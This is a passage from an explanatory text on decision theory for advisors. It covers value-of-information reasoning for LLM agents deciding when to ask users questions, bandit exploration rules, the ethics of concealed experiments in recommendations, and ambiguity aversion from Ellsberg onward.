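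The most obvious objection to "only in research" is that it denies some patients a treatment that would probably help them. The calculation includes their loss and weighs it against the gains to later patients from the evidence. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a health service may make that trade. Claxton and colleagues start from the principle that health gains count equally whoever receives them. Someone who thinks doctors owe more to their current patients will not accept the result just because the calculation is correct.

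Approving a treatment on condition that the manufacturer does the research would avoid this, but the condition is hard to enforce. If the manufacturer never runs the trial, the evidence is unchanged, and withdrawing the treatment would deny new patients what earlier patients received on the same evidence. Claxton and colleagues concluded that NICE could not credibly threaten to withdraw it.

There is also the practical objection that reviewers have to judge whether the stated uncertainty is credible, which is harder than judging whether a single estimate is reasonable. *Investing in new technology* (2003) identified the need to take all the current evidence into account as the main barrier. An analyst who leaves out half the studies will overstate how much there is to learn. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* also counts the delay to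 a recommendation as one of the costs of research.

### Deciding whether to ask the user

An advisor can do the same calculation for a question to the user. Suppose it assigns equal probability to the buyer needing one order or ten. If it recommends A, the expected result is the average of 0.60 and 6.00, which is 3.30. If it recommends trying B once, the expected result is the average of 0.55 and 6.265, or about 3.41. If it asks first and gives each buyer the right advice, the expected result is about 3.43. Asking adds 0.025 units, so the advisor should ask only if that gain outweighs the buyer's effort in answering. It could also skip the question and say, "For one order use A, and for ten try B first," which is longer but achieves the same result.

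*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that uses a language model to make this calculation. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want or have, such as each of 15 diseases, and the program finds the action with the highest expected utility. Next, the model proposes a few questions, each with a fixed set of answers. It predicts how the user would answer under each possibility and re-estimates its probabilities as if it had received each answer. For every question, the program averages the value of the best action over the possible answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and a fixed penalty for the user's effort. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and repeats the process. Otherwise, it acts.

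This makes the agent take the stakes into account, which a rule such as "ask until 90% confident" does not do. In one test, a correct guess of an animal earned 1 point, a correct diagnosis earned 10, and each question deducted 0.05. In one example, the agent stopped asking about the animal at 55% confidence and guessed correctly. For the patient, it was 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis but estimated that another question was worth 0.70, so it kept asking and reached the correct diagnosis.

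Dong and colleagues report that the agent matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across four kinds of task, including flight choice and online shopping. The comparison below comes from the combined animal and medical test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The alternatives had an advantage because the researchers tried nine settings at each cost and kept the best.

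| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (ask nothing) |

The agent won when the cost of a question was fairly low and lost when it was high. When the cost is close to zero, there is little to calculate. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, the agent scored 14.14, while a rule of always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40. At a cost of 0.05, the agent scored 9.07 and that rule scored 6.00.

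Dong and colleagues assume that the conversation ends when the agent acts, but a user who gets the wrong thing can often say so. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for these corrections in a system called REVOIR. It compares the value of asking first with the value of acting now and perhaps being corrected, so an action can provide information, as a trial order does.

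The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with another language model playing the user. To see whether value matters beyond uncertainty, they compared it with a version that aimed only to reduce uncertainty about what the user meant. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and no corrections allowed, REVOIR reached a correctness score of 0.55 after 5.6 questions, while the other version scored 0.54 after 9.1. When users could correct answers, REVOIR scored 0.57 after 3.6 questions and corrections, while the other version scored 0.58 after 6.9. The differences in correctness are tiny (a model shown the right answer scored only 0.62), so the benefit is mostly in saving the user time.

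The gain was larger on household tasks with hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk". When it had examples from other users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and REVOIR asked roughly a fifth as many.

Relying on corrections makes sense only if the user can recognize a mistake. Someone who gets the wrong milk will notice, but the 63-year-old who follows bad pension advice may not find out for years. An advisor that relied on her to correct it would therefore ask her too few questions.

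### Where the approximations fail

The losses at high cost in the table show a problem with the agent's probabilities. An agent with correct beliefs would ask only when it expected a net gain, so on average it would do at least as well as an agent that asks nothing. Dong and colleagues' agent did worse, which means it overestimated what its questions were worth. They found its probabilities reasonably calibrated for animals and less so for diseases.

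One likely cause is that the model re-estimates its beliefs from a prompt instead of using Bayes' rule, so its posteriors may not average to its prior. Suppose an advisor overreacts to a punctual order from B and raises the probability that B is good to 90% instead of 73%. B's expected rate is then 75%, and the advisor values the trial at 0.55 × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.083 per later order, more than twice the correct 0.035. The advisor's beliefs after a punctual and a late order, weighted by the probability of each, would also average about 59% instead of 50%. A designer can check for this error by comparing that average with the prior, which requires no knowledge of suppliers.

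Both systems also look only one question ahead, so they can miss the value of pieces of evidence that matter only in combination. In the earlier example, the advisor gives B a 30% chance of being good. One punctual order raises B's expected rate to 57%, still below A, so a one-step calculation puts the value of a trial at zero, even for a buyer with a thousand orders to come. Two punctual orders in a row would raise it to 68%, above A. A buyer with fifty orders who tries B, tries it again if the first order is punctual, and then commits can expect about 0.77 units more than from A alone. In the pension case, the spouse's age and health might change the advice only when both are known. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list this as a limitation of REVOIR.

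The formulas also assume that the user can still choose any option when the answer arrives. An agent partway through a long task no longer has all its options. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it at different points in the work. On one set of tasks that required software tools, agents that were never told the goal succeeded within three attempts in 40% of cases. Agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded in 78%, compared with 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. When the missing information was which data to use, success fell more gradually, from 46% when agents received it early to 25% near the end, which was below the 33% they achieved without it. The samples were small, and on a set of programming tasks, late information about rules and limits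 still helped.

It is also unclear how well these calculations identify the right moment to ask, rather than just keeping the number of questions low. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) tested this in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*. Their program learned to move around a simulated grid and could buy suggestions from a language model, which it did only when a cautious estimate of a suggestion's value exceeded the price. On one of two tasks, the program did slightly better than without advice, with about 80 requests instead of the 3,400 it would have made by asking at every step. Asking at every step was worse than never asking, because the suggestions were often wrong. But a simple schedule that made the same number of requests early in each episode did as well as the calculation. A version with a mathematical guarantee on its estimates had such wide error margins that it never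 asked.

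## Exploration bonuses, and advice that also serves later users

A buyer choosing between two suppliers for ten orders can work out in advance what to do after every possible run of deliveries. A computer generally cannot even store such a plan for thousands of choices among dozens of untested options, so programs that face these larger problems use shortcuts such as the exploration bonus.

### The bandit problem

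In a *bandit problem*, someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, and each choice reveals only the chosen option's reward. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) traces the problem itself to medicine, where researchers wanted trials that produced useful data while harming as few patients as possible.

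Researchers judge a decision rule by its *regret*, the total value it loses compared with always picking the best option. A buyer who knew B's true rate would expect 0.70 units per order, or 7 from ten orders. Ordering only from A brings 6, so its regret is 1 unit. The buyer who keeps tracking B's deliveries has a regret of about 0.54.

A program that always picks the option with the highest expected value never tries B, and its regret grows by 0.10 with every order. With a good exploration rule, regret grows more and more slowly, so the average loss per order approaches zero.

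### Rules that make a program explore

The *upper-confidence-bound* rule scores each option by the highest payoff that the data still make plausible, then picks the option with the highest score. One version, which Slivkins gives, is

score = average payoff so far + √(2 ln T ÷ n)

where T is the total number of choices and n is how often the program has tried the option. The square root is the exploration bonus. It shrinks as n grows, and an option with no tries at all goes first. If a high-scoring option is good, the program gains by choosing it, and if the option is bad, the results pull its score down.

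The guarantees for this rule concern long runs. Its worst-case regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, which is about the best any rule can achieve, but it can do badly over ten orders. Suppose A delivered 600 of 1,000 past orders on time. With T at 10, A scores 0.67. B scores 3.15 after one punctual order and 2.15 after one late order, although no real on-time rate can exceed 1. Even after nine late deliveries in a row, B would score 0.72 and get the tenth order. A buyer who followed this rule would therefore place all ten orders with B and average 5.5 units in total, less than the 6 from A alone.

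A milder version starts from the advisor's beliefs and adds one standard deviation to the expected value. B then scores 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.80, while A stays at 0.60 because it has no epistemic uncertainty.

*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, adds no bonus. The program picks each option with a probability equal to the chance that the option is best. B has an even chance of being better than A, so the program in effect tosses a coin for the first order. If B gets that order and delivers late, its chance of getting the next one falls to 22%. Russo and Van Roy (2013) proved in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* that regret guarantees for upper confidence bounds carry over to this rule when regret is averaged over the prior. But the program tosses the same coin whether the buyer needs one order or a thousand, and a buyer with a single order loses 0.025 units on average as a result.

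The *Gittins index*, which the mathematician John Gittins developed in the 1970s, does take future orders into account. If the buyer can switch at any time to a fallback supplier whose rate is known exactly, B's index is the fallback rate at which the buyer would be just willing to try B first. The calculation assumes a constant chance that another order will follow each one. If that chance is 90%, B's index is about 0.71, so the buyer should try B before settling for any supplier with a known rate below 71%. If no other order will follow, the index is 0.55. Always picking the option with the highest index is optimal when the options are independent and the chance of another order is constant.

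*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2017) proposes a rule that weighs expected loss against information. For each option, the program squares the expected loss compared with knowing the best option, then divides by the expected information the choice would give about which option is best. It picks the option, or the random mixture of options, with the lowest ratio. An order from B has an expected loss of 0.15 and yields 0.191 bits, so its ratio is 0.0225 ÷ 0.191, or about 0.12. An order from A has an expected loss of 0.10 but yields no information, so its ratio is infinite. No mixture of the two has a lower ratio than B alone, so the program orders from B.

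They compare this with the *knowledge gradient*, which adds to an option's expected value the gain from one trial multiplied by the number of choices still to come. For the first of ten orders, B scores 0.55 + 9 × 0.035 = 0.865.

| Rule for the first order | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| Expected value plus one standard deviation | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |
| Gittins index, 90% chance of another order | 0.60 | 0.71 | B |
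| Knowledge gradient, ten orders | 0.60 | 0.865 | B |
| Thompson sampling, probability of choosing | 50% | 50% | Either |
| Information-directed sampling, probability of choosing | 0% | 100% | B |

### What a score means to a user

The advisor's beliefs about B are the same in every row of the table, but only the first row gives the share of B's orders that the advisor expects to arrive on time. The other figures are meant to make a program behave well over many choices. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes exploration bonuses as additions to the reward that direct a program's search.

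In this example, B's score of 0.80 happens to equal its rate if it is the good supplier, so a buyer who read the score as a rating would mistake the best case for the average. Neither the score nor the 0.25 bonus included in it is the value of a trial, which depends on how many orders will follow.

The Gittins index is more meaningful because it can be used to determine when B is worth trying. But it isn't B's on-time rate, and it depends on the buyer's plans as well as on B. An advisor can use any of these rules to decide what to suggest, as long as it gives the user the expected rates separately and explains that B is worth trying for what the buyer would learn.

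### When a bonus approximates the value of information

The knowledge-gradient bonus is defined as a value of information, so it is in the same units as the payoff, grows with the horizon, and is zero if no result of the trial would change the next choice. A bonus of one standard deviation has only the first of these three properties. At 0.25, it matches the value of trying B for a buyer with about seven later orders. It is too large for a buyer with one later order, who should stay with A, and too small for a buyer with fifty, though that buyer would try B anyway.

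An exploration bonus also rewards uncertainty that doesn't matter. The supplier that delivers either 8% or 58% on time can never beat A, yet its standard deviation is 0.25 too. With a bonus of one standard deviation, it scores 0.58 and narrowly misses being chosen. With two, it scores 0.83, and the program places an order only to learn something useless. Thompson sampling never chooses this supplier, because its probability of being the best is zero.

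The more exact bonus sometimes does worse. Like other methods that look only one step ahead, the knowledge gradient gives a trial no value if B has only a 30% chance of being good. Russo and Van Roy show with a nearly identical example that a program following this rule can keep choosing the known option forever. Across a thousand orders, the buyer would lose 60 units on average compared with knowing the truth about B. The cruder bonus gives B a score of 0.68, so the buyer tries it. Information-directed sampling gives B the first order with 40% probability.

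Bonuses that depend only on an option's own uncertainty ignore what choosing that option would reveal about other options. Suppose a broker is known to deliver exactly 50% of orders on time, and also tells its customers B's true rate. Using the broker once and then the better supplier nine times brings 0.50 + 9 × 0.70 = 6.80 units, more than any strategy that learns about B by ordering from it. But upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling never choose the broker, because its own rate is already known and it cannot be the best option. The knowledge gradient and information-directed sampling both choose it. An advisor whose suggestions come from such a bonus might never propose a phone call to B's other customers.

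### When someone else gets the benefit

So far, the same buyer has borne the loss from the trial and used the result, but many advisors serve a stream of different people, each with one decision to make. If a thousand buyers each need a single order, an honest advisor recommends A every time, and nobody learns about B. A trial would leave one buyer 0.05 units worse off and each later buyer 0.035 units better off, so the group gains once two others follow. If B is the good supplier, a thousand buyers who all choose A lose 200 units in total.

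This assumes that the advisor is told how the orders turned out. If a chatbot is never told whether the goods arrived, later buyers learn nothing from a trial it encourages.

Publishing all the results does not solve the problem, because each buyer would still choose A. Slivkins proves a general version of this for two options. When every user sees the full history and picks what looks best, the chance that nobody ever tries the second option is at least the gap between the two prior expected values. For the suppliers that minimum is only 5%, but the actual chance is 100% because A's rate is already known and no delivery can change it.

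Economists and computer scientists study this conflict as *incentivized exploration*. Users arrive one at a time. The advisor sends each user a message, the user chooses freely, and the advisor sees the result but other users don't. In the basic version, the advisor can't pay users, so its only means of influence is knowing more than any one user.

### Concealing which recommendations are experiments

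Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, show how such an advisor can get users to explore by hiding an occasional experiment among many ordinary recommendations. A user advised to choose B can't tell whether B has done well for earlier users or the advisor is testing it. If the first explanation is likely enough, following the advice is still the user's best choice. With a fixed number of options, the method's regret grows at the same long-run rate as that of the best ordinary algorithms, plus additional regret that depends on the users' prior and can be very large.

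The method cannot start in the supplier example if buyers know A's rate and their own place in the queue. The first buyer advised to choose B would know that no one had tried it. The recommendation could then only be an experiment, so the buyer would choose A. The advisor needs private information that could show B to be the better choice.

Suppose buyers are also unsure about A. They think it is equally likely to deliver 50% or 70% on time, which still averages 60%, and the advisor has learned from earlier orders which is true. If the advisor discloses A's rate, buyers try B only when that rate is 50%, which is half the time. Suppose instead that the advisor only names a supplier, and recommends B whenever A's rate is 50% and in just under a third of cases when it is 70%. A buyer who hears "B" and reasons correctly will put A's expected rate slightly below 55%, and so will order from B.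 This raises the chance of a trial of B from a half to almost two thirds, the most that Slivkins's formula allows in this case.

In the extra cases, the buyer gives up a supplier that delivers 70% of orders on time for one expected to deliver 55%. One on-time order raises B's expected rate only to 66%, so the advisor would have to send at least two buyers to B before any later buyer gained.

Mansour and colleagues defend the practice with the fairness argument that nobody expects to do worse by following the advice than by ignoring it and relying on the prior. That is true here, because buyers who follow the advice average almost exactly 0.60, the same as if they had always chosen A. But a buyer told A's true rate would average 0.625. Mansour and colleagues compare a concealing advisor with no advisor, whereas a user who asks for advice presumably expects to hear what the advisor knows. By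 that standard, each buyer in the example loses 0.025 units on average so that other people can get information.

Concealment can also work when buyers don't know their place in the queue. Suppose the suppliers are the original ones, A's rate is known, and three buyers don't know the order in which they arrive. The advisor sends the first to B, then sends the other two to B if that order was punctual and to A if it was late. A buyer who hears "B" has a 48% chance of being the first buyer. Averaged over the chances of being first or later, B's expected rate is 61%, just above A's. With only two buyers it would be 59%, and they would refuse. So buyers who don't know their place will go along with the experiment exactly when it benefits the group.

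Both schemes assume that users reason by Bayes' rule, care only about expected payoff, and trust the advisor to follow its announced policy. Slivkins acknowledges that real users may dislike being singled out for an experiment, or be reluctant to follow a recommendation that comes without evidence.

### Showing each user part of the data

*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018, revised March 2026) describes an advisor that, instead of giving a bare recommendation, shows each user the choices and results of some earlier users and lets the user decide. The advisor fixes in advance whose results each user will see, so it cannot select results that favor an option. Anyone who sees another user's result also sees everything that user saw, so they don't need to guess why earlier users chose as they did.

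Exploration then happens by chance. The advisor divides the early users into small focus groups whose members see only their own group's results. Suppose both suppliers are new, A's true on-time rate is 60%, and buyers start with A and go by simple averages. In 40% of groups, the first order from A is late and the next buyer tries B. With ten groups, the chance that at least one second buyer tries B is over 99%. Later users see the results from all the groups. If everyone had seen one shared history, they might all have stayed with A after a good start and never tried B.

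With this two-level design, regret grows roughly as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret for a million users is on the order of 10,000 units, compared with 1,000 at the best possible rate. A more elaborate design, with several levels and overlapping groups, comes close to the best rate while still showing every user a sizable part of the history.

This is more honest than a concealed experiment, since every figure the user sees is real and nobody receives a recommendation that the advisor believes is inferior. But the advisor deliberately withholds data from members of the focus groups so that some of them will choose an option that fuller data would have shown to be worse. The losses from exploration fall on these members, although they are a small and shrinking fraction of all users.

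The method also depends on users starting without firm opinions. In simulations, Immorlica and colleagues found that the loss from persuading users was acceptable when a few observations could outweigh initial beliefs, and grew quickly when beliefs were stronger. A's long record is an extreme case. Buyers who know it will not abandon A after a few late deliveries, so focus groups would not lead anyone to B. Users in different groups may also talk to each other and find that the advisor has shown them different averages. Immorlica and colleagues suggest putting family members in the same group, which would help with the most obvious cases.

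### Users with information of their own

A concealing advisor relies on knowing everything its users know. But a driver may hear a traffic report on the radio, and a buyer may have a friend who has ordered from B. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (July 2026) study such cases in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*. They don't assume that users share one prior or follow advice whenever it is at least as good as the alternatives. In their model, users may choose any option that isn't clearly worse given what they know.

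In one of their examples, the first option has turned out to pay more than 0.4, while the second has an expected payoff of 0.4 and might pay 1. Half of the users privately know the earlier results. If the advisor may only give advice that every user would want to follow, it must always recommend the first option, because an informed user would reject the second. If it may make suggestions that some users refuse, it can keep suggesting the second option until an uninformed user accepts. If every user knows the earlier results, no message can get anyone to try the second option.

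The users who know least therefore bear the burden of the advisor's learning, because better-informed users decline. That seems a serious drawback for an AI advisor, whose users often ask because they know little about the subject.

Chakarov and colleagues also find cases where users' freedom to choose prevents any exploration. When users hold different priors, they may all reasonably keep to a safe middle option that never reveals which of the others is best. The same can happen when users won't switch for a small gain. These results assume that an option always gives the same result, so one trial is enough to learn its value. Options with noisy results, such as deliveries, would need more trials, each with a willing user.

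### Concealment, consent or payment

The strongest argument for concealment is that the alternatives distort the evidence. Mansour and colleagues point out that discounts attract people who care about discounts, and that payments for joining a medical trial appeal more to poorer patients. The results may therefore not apply to everyone else. This matters a lot for medicines or restaurants, where the outcome depends on the person, but much less for suppliers, since a delivery is about equally likely to be late whoever ordered it.

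They also cite medical trials as a field that already accepts some concealment. Researchers generally don't tell patients how a trial is going, because the news could bias patients and doctors. But informed consent rules require that patients know something about the trial, including that they are in one. The precedent supports hiding interim results, but it doesn't support telling a buyer who asked which supplier was better to "order from B" when the advisor expects A to be better and wants to test B.

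Some of the messages the theory allows would also look like lies in practice. In one construction by Chakarov and colleagues, the advisor sends the second user the reward the first user got from the uncertain option. If the first user didn't try that option, the advisor instead sends a random number from the upper half of the scale. A user who knows this policy can allow for it and is not deceived, but hardly any real user would know it, and someone who took the random number for a real result would be misled.

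Experimenting through recommendations also creates a problem with trust. Mansour and colleagues note that their method works just as well when the advisor's goals differ from the users', for instance when a seller prefers to recommend expensive products. A user cannot tell from a single recommendation whether an experiment serves the common good or the seller. If people learned that some recommendations were experiments, they might reasonably discount every recommendation, including those meant only for their benefit.

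Payment looks cheap in the supplier example. A discount of slightly more than 0.05 units makes B the better choice for a single order, and a hundred later buyers would gain 3.5 units from the result. B has its own reason to offer the discount because it needs customers. The buyer still gets an accurate account of both suppliers, with the discount listed separately. Mansour and colleagues say that money does not fully make up for possible harm to someone's health.

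The advisor could also ask buyers to try B. It might say, "A is the better choice for your order, at 60% against 55%. B is new, and if you tried it, later buyers would learn from the result." If one buyer in fifty agreed, the chance of at least one trial among the first hundred buyers would be about 87%. Each buyer who orders before the first trial still misses the 0.035, and volunteers may not be typical. But some buyers would lose little or nothing by trying B, such as those with weeks to spare before they need the goods, and the advisor can find them by asking.

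Differences between buyers may even remove the conflict. Slivkins notes that full disclosure can work well when users are diverse enough, although the proofs need strong assumptions. In the supplier example, a few buyers with ten orders to place are enough, because honest advice to them is to try B first for their own benefit. Buyers with a single order can keep choosing A until B's results come in, and switch if they are good.

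## Discounting options because their odds are unknown

A buyer who will order only once, and whose result no other buyer will see, has no use for learning about B but may still want to rate it lower because its odds are unknown. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known odds over unknown odds when the expected values are equal. Unlike a second deduction for thin evidence, this preference is not an error in the estimate, since a buyer can accept the 55% and still dislike not knowing whether B is good or poor.

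### Ellsberg's urns

The standard examples come from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In one example, two urns contain 100 balls each, and every ball is red or black. One urn has exactly 50 of each color, and the other has an unknown mixture. Bettors win $100 if they draw the color they bet on. Ellsberg reported that most people don't care which color they bet on, but prefer to draw from the 50-50 urn for either color.

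No probabilities fit these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn for a bet on red seems to think the chance of red in the other urn is below 50%. Preferring the known urn for a bet on black likewise suggests they think the chance of black in the other urn is below 50%, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". If they were choosing the better chance of winning, then

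P(red) > P(black)

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second line gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first line. The choices also break Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which holds that an event in which two options pay the same, here drawing a yellow ball, should not affect the choice between them.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal, since he mostly put the questions to colleagues and other acquaintances. But many kept to their choices after he explained the conflict, and he counted Savage among them. Many were also willing to give something up for known odds, and still preferred to bet on red in the known urn when it had only 49 red balls.

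### Three ways to value unknown odds

The original B is worse than A on average, so a buyer with one order should choose A whether or not they discount B for its unknown odds. To separate the theories, suppose instead that B is equally likely to deliver 40% or 90% of orders on time. Its expected rate is then 65%, against 60% for A.

Let U(a, θ) be the expected utility of option a if the true on-time rate is θ, and let μ(θ) be the probability that the advisor gives to that rate. Savage's theory, *subjective expected utility*, takes the average:

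V(a) = Σ μ(θ) × U(a, θ)

This values B at 0.65, with no discount. Only the average matters, so B is worth as much as a supplier with a long record of delivering 65%.

In *maxmin expected utility*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) derived from a weaker set of axioms, the buyer has a whole set C of probability assignments and values each option by the worst of them:

V(a) = min over μ in C of Σ μ(θ) × U(a, θ)

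If the buyer cannot rule out any probability from 0 to 100% that B is good, the worst case is that B is certainly poor. B is then worth 0.40, and the buyer chooses A. The result depends heavily on which probabilities the buyer can rule out. A buyer who could rule out every probability below 40% would value B at 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.60, the same as A.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the single set of weights μ but apply a function φ to each expected utility before averaging:

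V(a) = Σ μ(θ) × φ(U(a, θ))

If φ is a straight line, this gives the same choices as Savage's theory. If φ flattens as it rises, the possibility that B is poor lowers B's value by more than the equally likely possibility that B is good raises it. If φ is the square root, B scores ½ × √0.40 + ½ × √0.90 = 0.791. Squaring this gives 0.625, so the buyer would find a known on-time rate of 62.5% just as attractive as B. That is 2.5 percentage points below B's expected rate of 65%, and the buyer still chooses B.

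| How the buyer treats unknown odds | Value of B | Choice (A = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.65 | B |
| Smooth model, φ(x) = √x | 0.625 | B |
| Smooth model, φ(x) = ln x | 0.60 | Either |
| Smooth model, φ(x) = −1/x | 0.554 | A |
| Maxmin, nothing ruled out | 0.40 | A |

As φ becomes more curved, B's value falls towards 0.40, which is why Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

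Ellsberg had proposed his own compromise, a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst reasonable one, which gives the best estimate more weight the more confident the chooser is in it. For B this is ρ × 0.65 + (1 − ρ) × 0.40, where ρ is the degree of confidence, so the buyer chooses B if ρ is above 80%. He pointed out that such a rule favors familiar actions over innovations, even when the familiar ones are quite risky.

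### Ambiguity aversion and risk aversion

A buyer who accepts that supplier B has a 65% chance of delivering on time and still picks A for a single order is averse to ambiguity. People often attribute this preference to risk aversion, but risk aversion cannot explain it for a single order. The order is either on time or late, so anyone who prefers it on time should choose the supplier more likely to deliver on time, however much a late delivery would hurt.

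Risk aversion can matter when the buyer places ten orders at once. Suppose the buyer's business survives only if at least five arrive on time. The probability of that is 83% with A but 68% with B, because all ten orders depend on B's unknown rate, and if that rate is poor, fewer than five will probably arrive on time. With a supplier known to deliver exactly 65% of orders on time, the probability would be 91%. This buyer should choose A under ordinary expected utility, even without a special dislike of unknown odds.

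An advisor can therefore recommend A for these ten orders and justify it entirely by the consequences. It only has to know that the buyer needs five punctual deliveries. In the smooth model, the utility function u describes the attitude to risk and φ describes the attitude to ambiguity, so an advisor can ask about each attitude separately.

### The case that the discount is an error

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that Ellsberg's choices stop looking sensible when the chooser has to act in stages. For example, in the three-color urn, a maxmin bettor who knows nothing about the ratio of black to yellow values "black or yellow" at two thirds of the prize, since 60 of the 90 balls win, but values "red or yellow" at only one third, since there may be no yellow balls.

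Now suppose someone offers to reveal, before the bettor chooses, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the choice is between red and black. The chance of red is now between one third and one, and the chance of black is between zero and two thirds. The maxmin bettor therefore picks red, despite having planned to pick black.

A bettor who foresees this switch will refuse the information, because accepting it means ending up with "red or yellow", worth $33 in the worst case, instead of "black or yellow", worth $67. The bettor would even pay up to $33 to stay uninformed, which someone who uses a single set of probabilities never has a reason to do.

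The bettor could avoid the switch by resolving to stick to the original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the choice would then depend on a sunk cost. Suppose the bettor can pay a fee at the start to win the prize if the ball is yellow. Once the ball turns out not to be yellow, the fee is gone, and the choice between red and black is the same whether or not the bettor paid it. Yet a bettor who sticks to the plan picks black after paying the fee and red after not paying it.

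Defenders of maxmin can prevent the reversal by choosing the set of priors to suit the order in which information will arrive. For this urn, though, the set would have to include priors in which the share of red balls isn't one third, even though the bettor knows that it is.

A maxmin buyer can also fail to learn. If the buyer's set of priors includes certainty that B is poor, and the buyer updates each prior separately, no number of punctual deliveries will raise B's value above 0.40. But if the set runs only from a 10% to a 90% chance that B is good, three punctual deliveries in a row are enough to put B ahead of A.

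Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people make these choices because they have learned to avoid bets whose odds someone else can manipulate, and they misapply this habit to an urn that nobody has rigged. The habit may be reasonable when choosing suppliers, because supplier B controls much of what a buyer hears about it. But a buyer who suspects B of hiding something should lower the probability that B is good, and then needs no separate discount.

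### The case that the discount is reasonable

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) accept that breaking the axioms has drawbacks, but they think that inventing a prior does too. The axioms require only that beliefs be consistent with each other, so someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all of them and keep that belief whatever the evidence. Rationality must therefore also require some justification for beliefs, which can conflict with the consistency requirement when evidence is lacking.

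Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and may cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. The official could pick some numbers and maximize expected utility, but would then have to defend the decision to bereaved parents using numbers that had no basis. Gilboa and colleagues think it may be more rational to keep to a default or guard against the worst case. They concede that these approaches are also "less than perfectly rational", and conclude that sometimes no choice is perfectly rational.

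This is a serious objection to treating the 50% for B as knowledge. It does less to support any particular discount, because the buyer also has to choose the set of priors or the curve φ, and the same lack of evidence makes those choices arbitrary too. Ellsberg answered that people can often judge the worst reasonable case more confidently than the best estimate. That may be true of a supplier with a contractual minimum standard, but for an unfamiliar supplier, a worst case of 40% is as much a guess as an estimate of 50%.

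Ellsberg also anticipated the objection that his rule counts the bad possibilities twice, once in the estimate and again in the discount. His imagined chooser replies that the estimate rests on little evidence, and that the rule gives protection without giving up much on average. How much it gives up depends on whether the estimate is right. Suppose a buyer meets many new suppliers like B and always chooses A instead. This caution loses 0.05 units per order if half of the new suppliers are good and 0.15 if 70% are, but gains 0.05 if 30% are. So it improves the average result only if the estimate tends to be too optimistic, and a buyer with evidence of that should correct the estimate.

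The remaining case is a buyer who trusts the estimate as far as it goes but would still pay for known odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples give that buyer strong reasons to reconsider, particularly if more decisions will follow. The examples have much less force for a single order with no further information coming, because the buyer will have no later chance to switch or refuse to learn. I would not call a small discount an error there, though the buyer ought to know what they give up by applying it.

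### Which models fit people's choices

Whether people actually have such a preference is a separate question. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget 50 times among three assets, exactly one of which would pay out. One asset had a known one-third chance of paying out, and the other two shared the remaining two-thirds chance in an unknown ratio. People could avoid the unknown odds by holding equal amounts of those two.

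The researchers measured how much they had to shrink each person's budgets before the choices fitted a given theory, so a score of 0.9 means the person wasted at most 10% of the budget by that theory's standard. They tested a maxmin-type model that puts a weight α on the worse of the two uncertain payoffs and 1 − α on the better one. The model matches expected utility at α = ½ and approaches maxmin with no probabilities ruled out as α nears 1.

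This model fitted 42.9% of people better, while models that treat the unknown odds as a single known probability fitted 44.8% better. The remaining 12.3% were tied. The single-probability models are somewhat broader than expected utility. The best-fitting α was usually just above ½, which indicates mild ambiguity aversion on average, and values near 0 or 1 fitted worst.

The model gives the improved B a value of α × 0.40 + (1 − α) × 0.90, so a buyer prefers B when α is below 0.6. Most people in the experiment had an α below that. If their attitude to assets carries over to suppliers, which is a big assumption, most of them would choose B, and an advisor that applied full maxmin would steer them to A.

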